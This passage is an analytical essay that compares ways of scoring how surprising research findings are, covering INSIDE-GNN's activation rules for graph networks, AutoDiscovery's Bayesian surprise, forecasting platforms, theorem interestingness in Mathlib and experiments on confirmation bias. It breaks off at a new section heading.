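The rule on neurons 1 and 6 carries 1.99 bits of information in graph 1 and 1.08 in graph 2, for a total of 3.07. The paper reports 3.13 because it truncates the probabilities to two digits first. The rule's description length is 0.6 × 2 + 1 = 2.2, so its SI using the paper's total is 3.13 / 2.2 = 1.42. Neither graph in the other class contains a node that matches the rule, and the classes are equal in size, so the final score is also 1.42.

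The paper's example stops there, but the same table shows the effect of rescoring, which gives the cells of a reported rule a probability of 1, as in De Bie's method. Take a rule on neurons 1, 2 and 6, which only graph 1 supports. At first it carries

−log₂ 0.729 − log₂ 0.556 − log₂ 0.346 = 2.83 bits

and its SI is 2.83 / 2.8 = 1.01. After the update, neurons 1 and 6 contribute nothing. Only neuron 2 is still news, with 0.85 bits, and the SI falls to 0.30.

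The arithmetic is right, but the table in *On GNN explanability with activation rules* does not follow the model that the paper defines. In the example data, neuron 1 is active at 5 of the 21 nodes, so its column should add up to 5, but it adds up to 13.6. The columns appear to be ordered from the most to the least active neuron instead of by number. Fitting De Bie's formula to the example data gives neuron 1 a probability of about 0.29 in graph 1 instead of 0.73. The rule on neurons 1 and 6 then carries about 4.1 bits. The rule on neurons 1, 2 and 6 carries about 3.5 bits before the update and 0.9 after it, so rescoring has much the same effect as it does with the paper's table.

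A larger problem is that the score doesn't count the information needed to specify the rows. The 3.07 bits are the information gained from finding neurons 1 and 6 both active at two particular nodes, but the rule doesn't identify those nodes. Under the paper's probabilities, a reader who learns only that graphs 1 and 2 each contain some node where both neurons are active gains about 0.7 bits.

### Finding the best rule

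Twenty neurons form about a million possible sets, and INSIDE-GNN searches them exhaustively for each layer and class. It starts from the empty set and adds neurons one at a time. If it can add a neuron without losing any supporting graph, it does so immediately to avoid examining several versions of the same rule.

Before extending a set of neurons, the program computes an upper bound on the score of any set it could reach by doing so. The bound assumes the best case, in which the rule gains all the remaining neurons without losing a graph in its own class, is penalised only for the neurons it already has, and loses as much support as possible in the other class. If the bound is below the best score so far, the program skips all of those extensions.

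The method then reports the best rule, updates the background model and searches again, until it has ten rules or the best remaining score is below 10. Each run is separate and covers one layer and one class, so a rule in layer 3 can repeat information the reader already has from a rule in layer 2. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest adding the earlier layers to the background model.

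The time needed ranged from 3 minutes on their simplest dataset to 59 hours on the largest graphs, and they describe this only as evidence of feasibility.

### Tests on six datasets

One dataset, BA2, is synthetic. Each of its 1,000 graphs contains either a ring of five nodes or a "house", a square with a triangle on top. The other five datasets contain real molecules and proteins. The networks' accuracy on unseen graphs was 97% on BA2, 99% on Aids (molecules labeled for activity against HIV), and between 69% and 79% on the other four.

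Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues first tested whether the rules capture what the network does. They counted how many nodes in each graph activated each rule, and trained a decision tree to predict the network's answer from these counts alone. The trees matched the network on 86% to 98% of unseen graphs. On Aids, though, a tree that ignored the rules and always gave the more common answer would score about 80%, because four-fifths of the molecules belong to one class. The match shows that up to 60 sets of neurons hold most of the information about the network's answer. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues didn't train the same trees on rules chosen by a simpler ranking, so the match doesn't show that the background model helped to choose these sets.

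The second test used rules to explain individual decisions. A rule picks out part of a graph, called a mask, such as the nodes that activate the rule and their edges. Fidelity is the share of graphs for which the network's answer changes when the mask is removed, and infidelity is the share for which it changes when only the mask is kept. A good mask is small and has high fidelity and low infidelity. The table compares these simple node masks with those from GNNExplainer, a widely used method that learns a mask for each graph by perturbing the graph.

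| Dataset | Tree matches network | Fidelity, INSIDE-GNN | Fidelity, GNNExplainer | Infidelity, INSIDE-GNN | Infidelity, GNNExplainer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA2 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Aids | 0.96 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.01 |
| BBBP | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.10 |
| Mutagen | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| DD | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Proteins | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.04 |

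INSIDE-GNN has higher fidelity than the rival methods on every dataset. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues report an average gain of 207% over the best rival method, or 231% when they measure the change in the network's predicted probability. But they selected the rule and mask that maximised fidelity, from as many as 60 rules, so the comparison favours their method on this measure.

GNNExplainer has lower infidelity than INSIDE-GNN on four of the six datasets, and much lower on Aids. Part of the reason is that its masks are often larger. On the real datasets they keep about half of each graph, whereas INSIDE-GNN's keep about 10% on Aids. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because GNNExplainer's infidelity on Aids is only 0.06 even when it keeps five edges. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that one rule is not enough to determine a decision and that masks should combine several.

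The perfect infidelity on BA2 means very little because the masks there leave out only 0.2% of the graph, so keeping only the part they select is almost the same as keeping everything. Removing that part leaves almost nothing, and the network predicts "ring" every time. This changes the prediction for the houses, which gives a fidelity of about one half.

With masks of only five edges, fidelity on BA2 rises to 0.92, against 0.52 for the best competing method at that size. The breakdown by class makes this result, apparently the strongest in the paper, harder to interpret. With the mask removed, the network classified 84% of the rings as "houses". Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues point out that a ring cannot become a house without an added edge. The network was therefore misclassifying damaged graphs, and this change is poor evidence that the mask contained the basis for the original classification.

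All these tests alter the input graph. None of them switches off the neurons in a rule to see whether the network needs them.

### Finding out what a rule stands for

A chemist cannot interpret a rule such as "neurons 3, 6, 7, 9, 10 and 15 fire together", so INSIDE-GNN's second stage looks for a description of the nodes that activate each rule. The description can be a list of properties, such as how many neighbours a node has and how many triangles it belongs to, or a small subgraph that often surrounds these nodes.

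The second stage uses a different measure, weighted relative accuracy. For a description that covers some of the nodes, it is

(share of all nodes covered) × (share of covered nodes that activate the rule − share of all nodes that do)

The measure has a maximum of 0.25 when half of the nodes activate the rule. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues say they could have used subjective interestingness here too, but chose this more common measure, which does not depend on what the reader expects.

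The best result on BA2 is the rule on the six neurons above, which are active together in 474 of the house graphs and only 16 of the ring graphs. The nodes that activate the rule have two neighbours, are not in a triangle, and have one neighbour that is in one. This description matches the bottom corners of the house and scores 0.24.

INSIDE-GNN assigned another rule to the house class whose description, nodes with two neighbours and no triangles nearby, scores 0.21. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues note that this is a general property of BA2 graphs, not of houses in particular. It can't describe any part of a house, because every node of a house either belongs to the triangle or is next to it. The rule still passed the test of interestingness for "house", and an analyst who used the class as the rule's label would have misread it.

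The results on Mutagen, a set of molecules that may cause mutations, are easier to check against outside knowledge. Several of the subgraphs are known toxic structures or pieces of them, including a nitrogen atom with two oxygens (a nitro group) and a nitrogen with two hydrogens (part of an aromatic amine). Rescoring had removed overlap in the activations, but some subgraphs were still the best description of more than one rule, so the reader received the same meaning more than once. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues suggest that the network may hold duplicate features, that the rules may centre on different atoms of the same structure, or that the descriptions may be too crude to tell the rules apart.

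### Expected rates and expected meanings

The score measures how far the activations of a set of neurons depart from the firing rates in the background model, and how much larger that departure is in one class than in the other. The background model includes no expectations about nitro groups, triangles or how the network reaches its answer.

Suppose two rules on Mutagen each have three neurons, the same probabilities and the same number of supporting graphs. They get the same score, even if one marks nitro groups, which chemists already regard as a warning sign, and the other marks a harmless-looking fragment that no chemist would connect with mutations. The second rule would tell a chemist far more about the network, or about a flaw in its training data. Finding out what the rules mean doesn't change either score, because the update applies only to the table of activations.

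Even the expected rates come from totals in the data, not from any particular person's beliefs. Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues write "we assume that this information is known". This sensibly screens out patterns that follow from some neurons being more active than others, but it makes the score subjective only in the technical sense that it depends on a background model. They did not ask chemists in any experiment which rules were surprising.

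Adding expectations about meaning is harder than adding another total. A chemist may well expect that some neuron responds to nitro groups, but before anyone has analysed the network, they have no reason to think it is neuron 7 rather than neuron 12. An expected total for a particular row or column can't express this expectation about the network as a whole. An analyst could set an expected rate for a group of cells, such as those for neuron 7 at the nodes in nitro groups, but only after deciding what neuron 7 probably means.

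### Later work

In 2022 the same group worked on both stages. In *Improving the quality of rule-based GNN explanations*, Kamal, Vincent and colleagues kept the score but replaced the exhaustive search with faster, approximate searches. Beam search, which keeps only the 20 best candidates at each step, took under 20 minutes in every experiment, while the exhaustive search took 69 hours on Mutagen in their tests. The two searches gave masks with similar fidelity and infidelity on Mutagen. On Aids, beam search lowered infidelity from 0.77 to 0.07, but its masks covered 73% of each graph instead of 12%.

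They also found a case where an exhaustive search gave a worse list of rules than a random tree search. For the rings in BA2, the exhaustive search found a first rule that scored 700, but the best remaining rule scored 261, for a total of 961. The random tree search started with a slightly worse rule, at 674, but then found one at 433, for a total of 1,107. De Bie's guarantee for lists built one step at a time doesn't extend to a score that subtracts one class from another.

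Veyrin-Forrer, Kamal and colleagues, in *What Does My GNN Really Capture?*, turned to the second stage with a program called DISCERN. It builds a graph edge by edge, looking for one whose activations come as close as possible to the rule while its bonds remain realistic. The graphs were closer to the rules than those from other methods on all three datasets. When the group used them as masks, one version lowered infidelity on Aids from 0.77 to 0.03, about the same as GNNExplainer, but fidelity fell from 0.18 to 0.03. (These figures measure changes in predicted probability.)

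More recent work has moved away from the maximum-entropy score. LIRIS's publication list for Ataollah Kamal, who co-wrote INSIDE-GNN, includes papers from 2023 and 2025 on explaining GNNs with game theory, including Shapley values, which divide the credit for an outcome among the things that contributed to it. Two of his co-authors on INSIDE-GNN, Plantevit and Robardet, turned to logic. Ragno, Plantevit and Robardet (2025) approximate the last part of a trained GNN with a layer from which they can read logical rules. *On Logic-Based Self-Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) presents a network that provides such rules for its own decisions.

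The most similar recent method from another group is *ActiMine-GNN*, which Raj and Mileo presented at a workshop in October 2025. It builds the same kind of binary table but keeps sets of neurons that often fire together, then ranks each set by the share of graphs containing it that belong to the class. A maximum-entropy filter is optional. Raj and Mileo object to the amount of computation that INSIDE-GNN's repeated searches require.

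They report that the highlighted part of the graph is enough to reproduce the network's answer in 88% to 94% of cases, and that their explanations are smaller than those of rival methods. The claim about size is doubtful because their figures for how much of a graph GNNExplainer and PGExplainer keep match, except in the last digit, Veyrin-Forrer and colleagues' figures for how much these methods leave out. For example, PGExplainer's masks on BA2 cover 95% of the graph in one paper and about 5% in the other.

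Geng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *LOGICXGNN* that rule-based methods for explaining GNNs often optimise and test their rules in terms that users can't interpret, and neglect the quality of the subgraphs that users finally see. This criticism applies to INSIDE-GNN's decision trees because they show that the rules predict the network's answer, but not that anyone has understood the rules.

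### Language models

As of December 2026, no one appears to have published work applying this score to a language model, although several projects use parts of the approach. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) applies description length to SAEs. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) mines frequent text patterns for each SAE feature and evaluates them by how accurately they predict when the feature fires. This tests the label but doesn't account for the reader's expectations.

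The nearest counterpart to activation rules is in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026). This study identified the neurons that most influenced the predictions of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, linked neurons that repeatedly appeared together, and searched the resulting graph for tightly connected communities. It then tested communities by intervening on their neurons. On prompts that call for the word "an", removing a group of six neurons changed the model's predictions by a median Kullback-Leibler divergence of 4.99. Keeping those six, plus four neurons that are always on, while removing the other neurons of the same type in those layers changed the predictions by only 0.053. INSIDE-GNN lacks this kind of evidence, but the study's method bases communities on how often neurons appear together and doesn't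 weigh them against an analyst's expectations.

INSIDE-GNN's table would carry over easily to a language model, with tokens as rows and SAE features as columns, but the search would be harder to adapt. The largest SAE that Templeton and colleagues trained has about 12 million features that fire, which makes some 70 trillion pairs and far more sets of three, so even beam search would need a shortlist of features. The analyst would also have to choose the two classes to compare, such as honest and deceptive replies, because a language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, whereas a GNN that answers yes or no already provides two classes. The subtraction between classes would then depend on how well the chosen texts represent that contrast.

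## Asking for beliefs about a claim and measuring how far a result moves them

The maximum-entropy score leaves out what an analyst expects a feature to mean. The alternative is to ask the analyst how probable they think a claim is before and after seeing a result, and to score the result by how far apart the two answers are.

### Rare observations and changed beliefs

Itti and Baldi named this distance Bayesian surprise in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention* (2005). They measure it by the Kullback-Leibler divergence from an observer's old beliefs to the new ones. *Driven by Compression Progress* (2008) dates the measure to 1995, when it was used as a curiosity reward for learning programs.

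Data carry no surprise if they leave every hypothesis as probable as before, however improbable the data were. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* (Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues, 2016) explains this with an example from Itti and Baldi's later work, a television showing static. Suppose static makes each of the screen's 10,000 pixels black or white at random, and the viewer thought there was a 1% chance of static before turning the television on. The first frame carries about 10,000 bits of information, because nobody could have predicted that exact pattern. It also raises the viewer's belief that the television is showing static from 1% to nearly 100%, which is 6.6 bits of surprise. The second frame carries another 10,000 bits of information but almost no surprise, because the viewer is already nearly certain of static.

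The amount of surprise depends on which hypotheses the observer distinguishes. In Zarcone and colleagues' version, a viewer who expects CNN and gets the BBC is slightly surprised, but someone who understands no English and sees both as channels they can't follow learns very little. Similarly, an analyst who only wants to know whether a feature is related to toxicity learns little from hearing which toxic structure it marks.

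Itti and Baldi tested their measure on eye movements. Eight people watched video clips while a program computed the surprise of each patch of the image from simple properties such as colour and motion. About 72% of gaze shifts landed on places with above-average surprise, rising to 84% when all four viewers of a clip chose the same place. Surprise predicted gaze nearly 20% better than the next best measure, which detected outliers. This is good evidence about attention to moving images, but the program's "beliefs" concerned colours and edges, so we can learn little from it about how people respond to scientific claims.

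Belief change is also sometimes a worse predictor of what people report than information content is. In *Measuring surprisal in sound sequences*, listeners' ratings of how unpredictable a sequence was followed its average information content much more closely than its Bayesian surprise. This result counts less against Bayesian surprise because the listeners rated unpredictability, which is what information content measures.

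### How AutoDiscovery measures a language model's beliefs

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to scientific claims. It describes a system of language-model agents that receives a dataset but no research question. The system proposes a hypothesis about the data, writes and runs Python code to test it, and interprets the output. It searches for hypotheses whose results surprise a language model, which stands in for the scientist.

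To measure the model's belief, the system asks it repeatedly whether the hypothesis is true or false. The model picks its words partly at random, so the answers can differ from one attempt to the next. The system asks n times with only the hypothesis in the prompt and n times with the result added. If k answers are "true" before the result and m are "true" after it, the two beliefs are

before: Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k)

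after: Beta(1 + k + m, 1 + (n − k) + (n − m))

A Beta distribution is a curve over the possible values of a probability, from 0 to 1. Beta(a, b) has mean a/(a + b) and narrows as a + b grows, so it can represent both the model's belief and how firm it is. The Bayesian surprise is the divergence from the curve before the result to the curve after it. A result counts as a surprise only if the mean also crosses 0.5 or moves exactly onto it.

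Suppose the claim is that forcing a certain feature to a high value makes a model lie more often. Asked ten times, the language model answers "true" eight times. It then sees an experiment in which the feature made no difference, and answers "true" once. Its belief goes from Beta(9, 3), with a mean of 0.75, to Beta(10, 12), with a mean of 0.45. The divergence from Beta(a, b) to Beta(a′, b′) is

ln( B(a, b) / B(a′, b′) ) + (a′ − a)·ψ(a′) + (b′ − b)·ψ(b′) − (a′ + b′ − a − b)·ψ(a′ + b′)

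where B is the beta function, which makes the area under each curve equal 1, and ψ is the digamma function, the slope of the logarithm of the gamma function. Here the four terms are

8.87 + 2.25 + 21.98 − 30.68 ≈ 2.4

The unit is the nat, which is like the bit but uses natural logarithms, and 2.4 nats is about 3.5 bits. The result counts as a surprise because the mean has crossed 0.5.

| "True" before | "True" after | Mean before | Mean after | Divergence (nats) | Surprise? |
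|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 2.43 | yes |
| 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.08 | no |
| 8 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.75 | 0.55 | 1.28 | no |
| 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.58 | 0.45 | 0.50 | yes |

In the second row, the model gives the same answers before and after, but the divergence is still positive because the formula counts the second ten answers as new evidence, which narrows the curve. Without the crossing rule, a result that left the model's answers unchanged would still get some credit.

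The rule also discards real changes of belief. In the third row, the model went from mostly "true" to mostly "false", but the result does not count as a surprise because the formula averages the two sets of answers and the average stays above 0.5. The result in the fourth row moved the model less but counts as a surprise because the model started close to undecided. In the original version, the search receives only the yes or no in the last column, so it treats the first and fourth rows as equally good.

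### What the number depends on

The size of the divergence depends on choices that have nothing to do with the claim, such as the number of answers collected and the direction of the divergence. Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o 30 times per stage and o4-mini eight times. Thirty answers in the same proportions as the first row, 24 "true" before and 3 after, would give 7.6 nats instead of 2.4. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (2022) defines Bayesian surprise in the other direction, from the new belief to the old, which would turn the 2.4 nats into 5.1. So the scores can rank claims that went through the same procedure, but comparing them with scores from a different procedure, or adding them to the bits of a maximum-entropy model, would make no sense.

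In February 2026, Agarwal and colleagues added to the paper a list of changes to the system that fix several of these problems. The system now measures surprise by how far the mean moves, which they consider easier to interpret than the divergence. It scales this shift by the largest one possible under the settings, and gives larger rewards for larger shifts. The model chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", because a model that leans moderately towards a claim may say "true" almost every time if it can only answer "true" or "false". It can also decline to comment, which separates ignorance from evenly balanced evidence.

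They kept the averaging of answers from before and after the result, and defended it with a test on the claim that health is a strong predictor of lifespan. GPT-4o's initial belief was 0.96. After they showed it 25 invented findings for the claim and 25 against, its answers dropped to 0.51, about what one would expect with no prior knowledge of health. Averaging gave 0.74, which they consider more reasonable. But if the 50 findings balance, their likelihood ratio is 1 and Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.96. Averaging keeps the model from abandoning its earlier belief altogether, but it doesn't calculate how much the evidence should have moved that belief.

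### Did the results surprise people?

AutoDiscovery organises its search as a tree, with each new hypothesis building on the ones above it. It favours branches that have produced surprises but also tries less explored ones. On 21 datasets from fields such as biology and economics, with 500 hypotheses per dataset, it found 5% to 29% more surprises than other search methods, and it did best on 17 of them. These are surprises to the language model, so the comparison shows that the search is good at maximising the score it optimises.

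To test whether people would be surprised too, Agarwal and colleagues ran the search with four scores on four datasets and had three annotators judge each of 1,620 resulting hypotheses. One score was Bayesian surprise. For the other three, they asked the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, and used the share of "yes" answers.

| Score that guided the search | Surprised annotators | Annotators' interest | Annotators' rating of usefulness |
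|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Model calls it surprising | 0.11 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Model calls it interesting | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Model calls it useful | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.78 |

The first column shows the main result. Two-thirds of the hypotheses that the search found using Bayesian surprise also surprised the annotators (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 0.71), compared with at most a fifth for the other scores. A model's change of belief evidently predicts human surprise far better than its judgment of what is surprising.

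The annotators were workers on the recruitment platform Prolific with a master's degree or doctorate in mathematics, computing, engineering or natural science, and they typically spent 20 minutes on 20 hypotheses. The abstract overstates their expertise by calling them domain experts. The share of surprises varied little with how familiar annotators were with the dataset, at 0.64 for low familiarity, 0.66 for medium and 0.62 for high. The overall figure of 0.67 is higher than all three, so it can't be their average and must come from another calculation, which the paper does not explain.

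The meaning of "surprised" is also unclear here. Annotators were asked how far they believed each hypothesis, whether knowing the answer would be useful to them or to science, and whether the hypothesis was interesting, but none of the listed questions covered their belief after seeing the result. Presumably a result counted as surprising if it contradicted the annotator's earlier belief, in which case someone who answered at random would be surprised about half the time. Most of AutoDiscovery's surprises were hypotheses that the language model expected to hold but the data did not support. Someone inclined to believe any plausible statement would be surprised by nearly all of these, even without sharing the model's particular view of the subject.

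The other two columns, interest and usefulness, matter more for a score meant to save a reader's time, and their ratings were practically the same for all four scores. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that interest and usefulness are too vague to guide a search. Another possibility is that surprising results are no more useful to people than other results. The study can't show which explanation is right, because annotators seem to have rated the hypotheses without seeing how they turned out.

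### Surprises that earlier results had already given away

In the original AutoDiscovery, the model's starting belief about each hypothesis does not account for what the system has already found. If the system discovers that income predicts savings in one group, it can score the same relationship in the next group as surprising again. Data mining removes this redundancy by updating the background model after each pattern.

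In *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery* (June 2026), Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues measured how the number of surprises changes when starting beliefs take earlier results into account. They took runs of 200 hypotheses on five datasets and asked GPT-5-mini for its starting belief again, this time showing it the 25 most similar earlier hypotheses and their results. A surprise here meant a shift of at least 0.3 in the average answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average run had 85 surprises under the old starting beliefs and about 53 under the new ones, a drop of 37%.

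That drop is a net figure. Earlier results removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number, because they sometimes led the model to predict the wrong outcome. Showing the model every earlier result instead of the 25 closest worked slightly less well and cost much more.

A small study with human experts suggests the same. Experts in neuroscience and social science looked at AutoDiscovery's hypotheses, each alongside the five most similar earlier ones. They judged that earlier results had largely revealed the answer for 13 of the 44 neuroscience hypotheses that had surprised the model (30%) and 8 of the 32 in social science (25%). The paper doesn't say how many experts took part, and the appendix that should describe the study is still a placeholder.

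To fix this, Agarwal and colleagues rewarded the search only for surprises that remained after the update, but it found almost exactly as many of them as before. The system could score an experiment only after choosing and running it, and within a branch it chose at random from a list of ideas it had already written. De Bie's method avoids this difficulty because it can calculate the score of every candidate pattern before showing any of them to the reader.

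Changing which hypotheses the system tested helped. It discarded a hypothesis if earlier results alone moved the model's belief by more than 0.2, preferred hypotheses unlike those already tested, and removed near-duplicates before running them. Together these changes raised the number of remaining surprises by 31%, about 41 more per run of 500. Removing near-duplicates accounted for roughly half of the gain. With all three changes in place, whether the reward used the old or the updated beliefs again made little difference.

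Agarwal and colleagues warn that the new search may skip hypotheses worth revisiting with stronger evidence, because it is designed to treat them as already known. This would be a serious problem in interpretability, where the field may need a second experiment on a well-known feature.

### Whose beliefs should count

Ideally, the ranking would use the beliefs of the individual analyst whose time it is meant to save. But the analyst can't say how far a result moved their beliefs until they have read it, and by then the ranking is too late to help. Asking only for their beliefs beforehand takes less time, but they still have to consider every claim on the list. With millions of features, someone or something else has to answer in the analyst's place.

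The beliefs measured could be those of the field as a whole. DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019), in *Predict science to improve science*, point out that researchers judge a new result partly by how surprising it is, but have no systematic way to record what the field believed before the study. Without a record, almost any result can look obvious afterwards. They propose collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answer, and set up a website for this, the Social Science Prediction Platform. Researchers post a survey of 5 to 15 minutes about a planned study, and other people predict its results. Behavioral Scientist's *Solving the Problem of “Obviousness” with Prediction Platforms* adds that researchers can look at the forecasts before running the study and make sure to measure whatever the forecasters are most unsure about.

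The platform has shown that this is practical. *Forecasting the SSPP Research Results* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) counts 100 projects posted from 2020 to 2024, with more than 53,000 forecasts, and results for 66 of the projects.

It is less obvious whose forecasts to collect. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) found that academic rank, citations and experience in the area did not make forecasts more accurate. Experts as a group did better than non-experts, but no better at ranking an experiment's treatments from least to most effective. Some non-experts beat the experts, and DellaVigna and Pope could identify them in advance from their effort, confidence and earlier forecasts. Accuracy isn't the only consideration, though. If most experts share a mistaken belief, a surprise score meant to measure what would be news to them has to represent that belief.

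Averaging forecasts can hide disagreement. Suppose half of a field gives a claim a 10% probability and the other half gives it 90%, and an experiment then brings everyone to 90%. The average forecast rises from 50% to 90%, a surprise of 0.53 bits. But the first half of the field moved by 2.54 bits and the second half didn't move, which averages 1.27 bits per person. The score of the average belief cannot exceed the average of the individual scores, and the gap is largest for claims that divide the field most. A useful record would therefore keep the individual forecasts.

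As of December 2026, there appears to be no comparable collection of forecasts for interpretability. Templeton and colleagues remarked, after seeing the result, that they might not have predicted the role of the internal-conflict feature. A forecast collected beforehand would replace that kind of remark. Forecasts would suit planned experiments well. For example, before forcing a feature to a high value, a team could ask 30 colleagues whether the model will change its answer. Findings from a search are harder to forecast, because nobody can ask what feature 31164353 responds to until someone has found it. Forecasters could still predict more general outcomes, such as whether a search of a given model will find any feature that passes a stated test for deception.

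A language model is the cheapest stand-in for an analyst, and the only one that could score millions of claims. It can also give a starting belief uninfluenced by the result, as long as the result wasn't in its training data. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that what surprises the model is only a proxy for what is new to people, and suggest giving the model access to the research literature. For interpretability, that would include at least the published findings on the network being studied. Even then, the model's beliefs would approximate those of an average reader of the literature, but the ranking is often meant for an analyst who knows one network well.

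*Interestingness First Classifiers* (Sato, 2025) has a language model compare measurements in pairs and choose the one that would make the more interesting basis for a prediction. For predicting whether an office is occupied, the model chose humidity (about 85% accurate) over whether the lights are on (about 99% accurate). Sato reports that measurements with no predictive power often rank near the top because they would be fascinating if they worked. The method drops them later, when it fits a classifier to the data. Ranking untested feature labels this way would have the same problem without that check, and the top claims would include many that are interesting mainly because they are false.

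### Can one number capture what experts value?

Even a perfect measure of belief change might miss much of what makes a finding worth reading. Interpretability has no large record of which findings its experts consider important, but mathematics does. In *What makes a theorem interesting?*, Gangloff (2026) looked at Mathlib, a large library of computer-checked mathematics, to see which theorems mathematicians had singled out by listing them as a file's main results, including them in curated lists such as "100 theorems", or naming them.

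Gangloff then tested how well various scores pick out these theorems. Given two theorems from the same area of mathematics, one that mathematicians singled out and one that they didn't, the table shows the probability that a score ranks the first higher. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Score | Main results | Curated lists | Named theorems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of proof relative to statement | 0.685 | 0.666 | 0.693 |
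| Length of the chain of earlier results it rests on | 0.725 | 0.715 | 0.708 |
| Weighted combination of 15 measurements | 0.783 | 0.833 | 0.830 |
| Language model's rating of the statement | 0.759 | 0.814 | 0.767 |
| Combination plus language model | 0.813 | 0.871 | 0.844 |

The combination of measurements did better than any single one, and adding the language model's rating improved it further. The combination used only measurements available once the theorem had a proof, and adding how often later proofs used the theorem did not improve it.

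One of the measurements was how improbable the theorem's statement was under a general language model, and greater improbability counted against the theorem. This is evidence against ranking by improbability alone. It is weaker evidence against Bayesian surprise, because the measurement is the information content of the wording, and a statement full of odd notation can be very improbable as text without changing anyone's beliefs. Gangloff did not measure how far a proof moved anyone's belief in a theorem, and many mathematicians may have been confident of results of this kind long before they were proved.

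The study also offers evidence on whether one score can serve a whole field. The three groups of selected theorems hardly overlapped, but one shared set of weights kept 91% to 99% of the predictive power of each group's own weights. Separate weights for each branch of mathematics, such as algebra or probability, predicted no better than common ones. Individual paper authors did differ consistently in their tastes, but these differences were small compared with what they shared. If interpretability researchers are similar, a common score with a small personal adjustment could work reasonably well. However, the study measured shared standards for what makes a theorem important, and people who agree on those can still start with very different beliefs about a particular claim.

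The weighted combination worked much less well on definitions. Measurements available when someone wrote a definition predicted its selection with a probability of only 0.61, while measurements of its later use reached 0.68. A feature label may be more like a definition than a theorem, since much of its value depends on whether other researchers can build on it, and good labels may be just as hard to recognise early. A computer has also checked the proofs of all Mathlib's theorems, so the mathematicians who chose among them never had to judge which ones were true.

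## Confirmation bias and whether a surprise score corrects it

Unlike the mathematicians who chose among Mathlib's theorems, an interpretability researcher has to judge whether a finding is true as well as whether it matters, and prior beliefs can distort that judgement. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret and remember information in ways that support what one already believes. Ranking unexpected findings first could correct this bias, depending on where the bias enters.

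### How people favour what they already believe

Confirmation bias refers to three habits: looking for cases that fit a belief, reading unclear evidence as fitting it, and holding unwelcome evidence to a higher standard.

In *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*, Wason (1960) told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. After each set, they learned whether it followed the rule, and they were to announce the rule once they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Many students guessed something narrower, such as numbers going up by two, and proposed sets like 8, 10, 12, which fit both their guess and the actual rule.

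Only six students got the rule right at their first announcement, while 22 got it wrong and one never announced a rule. The six had proposed an average of eight sets, and more of these conflicted with their earlier reasoning than agreed with it. The 22 had proposed an average of fewer than four, and 15 of them had tried no sets that conflicted with their ideas.

Trying cases that fit a guess can be a sensible way to test it. If the rule had been "even numbers going up by two", a student who guessed "going up by two" could have found the mistake by trying 3, 5, 7. The strategy fails when the guess is too narrow, because then every case that fits the guess also fits the rule. *Sensible reasoning in two tasks*, a later study of such problems, suggests explanations other than confirmation bias.

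Darley and Gross (1983), in *A Hypothesis-Confirming Bias in Labeling Effects*, studied how people interpret ambiguous evidence. In the study, 67 undergraduates learned about a schoolgirl, Hannah, who came from a prosperous home in one version and a poor one in the other. Some of the students then watched a video of her answering 25 test questions. *Defined by your category* describes the video as deliberately mixed, with Hannah getting difficult questions right but sometimes seeming distracted and struggling. Students who knew only her background placed her near her grade level in both versions. Those who also saw the test placed the prosperous Hannah above her grade level and the poor Hannah below it, although her performance was identical.

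In the best-known experiment on double standards, Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979) showed 48 Stanford students two invented studies with opposite conclusions about whether capital punishment deters murder. Half the students supported capital punishment and half opposed it. The researchers also varied which research method went with which conclusion. Guess and Coppock (2020) reported the original ratings of how convincing the studies were, on a scale from −8 to 8, and repeated the experiment with 118 people.

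| | Study finding that it deters | Study finding that it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, 1979 | 1.4 | −1.8 |
| Opponents, 1979 | −2.1 | 0.1 |
| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | −0.1 |
| Opponents, repeat | −1.5 | 0.7 |

The 1979 paper is more famous for a second claim, that mixed evidence pushed the two sides further apart. This claim has held up badly. It relied on students' own accounts of how their views had changed, and every student saw the same mixture of evidence. When Guess and Coppock randomly varied the mixture, both sides moved toward the evidence they saw. *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes* likewise reports that genuine polarisation is infrequent.

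In *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, Edwards and Smith (1996) had students with firm opinions rate short arguments on seven issues. On five of the issues, the students judged arguments against their view to be about half as strong as arguments for it. They also spent longer reading the opposing arguments, and most of the thoughts they later listed were refutations. Scientists apply a similar double standard. In *Misperceptions About Perceptual Bias*, Gerber and Green (1999) cite a 1993 study by Koehler in which parapsychologists and their critics both gave lower ratings to research that contradicted their views.

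### When doubting a result is sound reasoning

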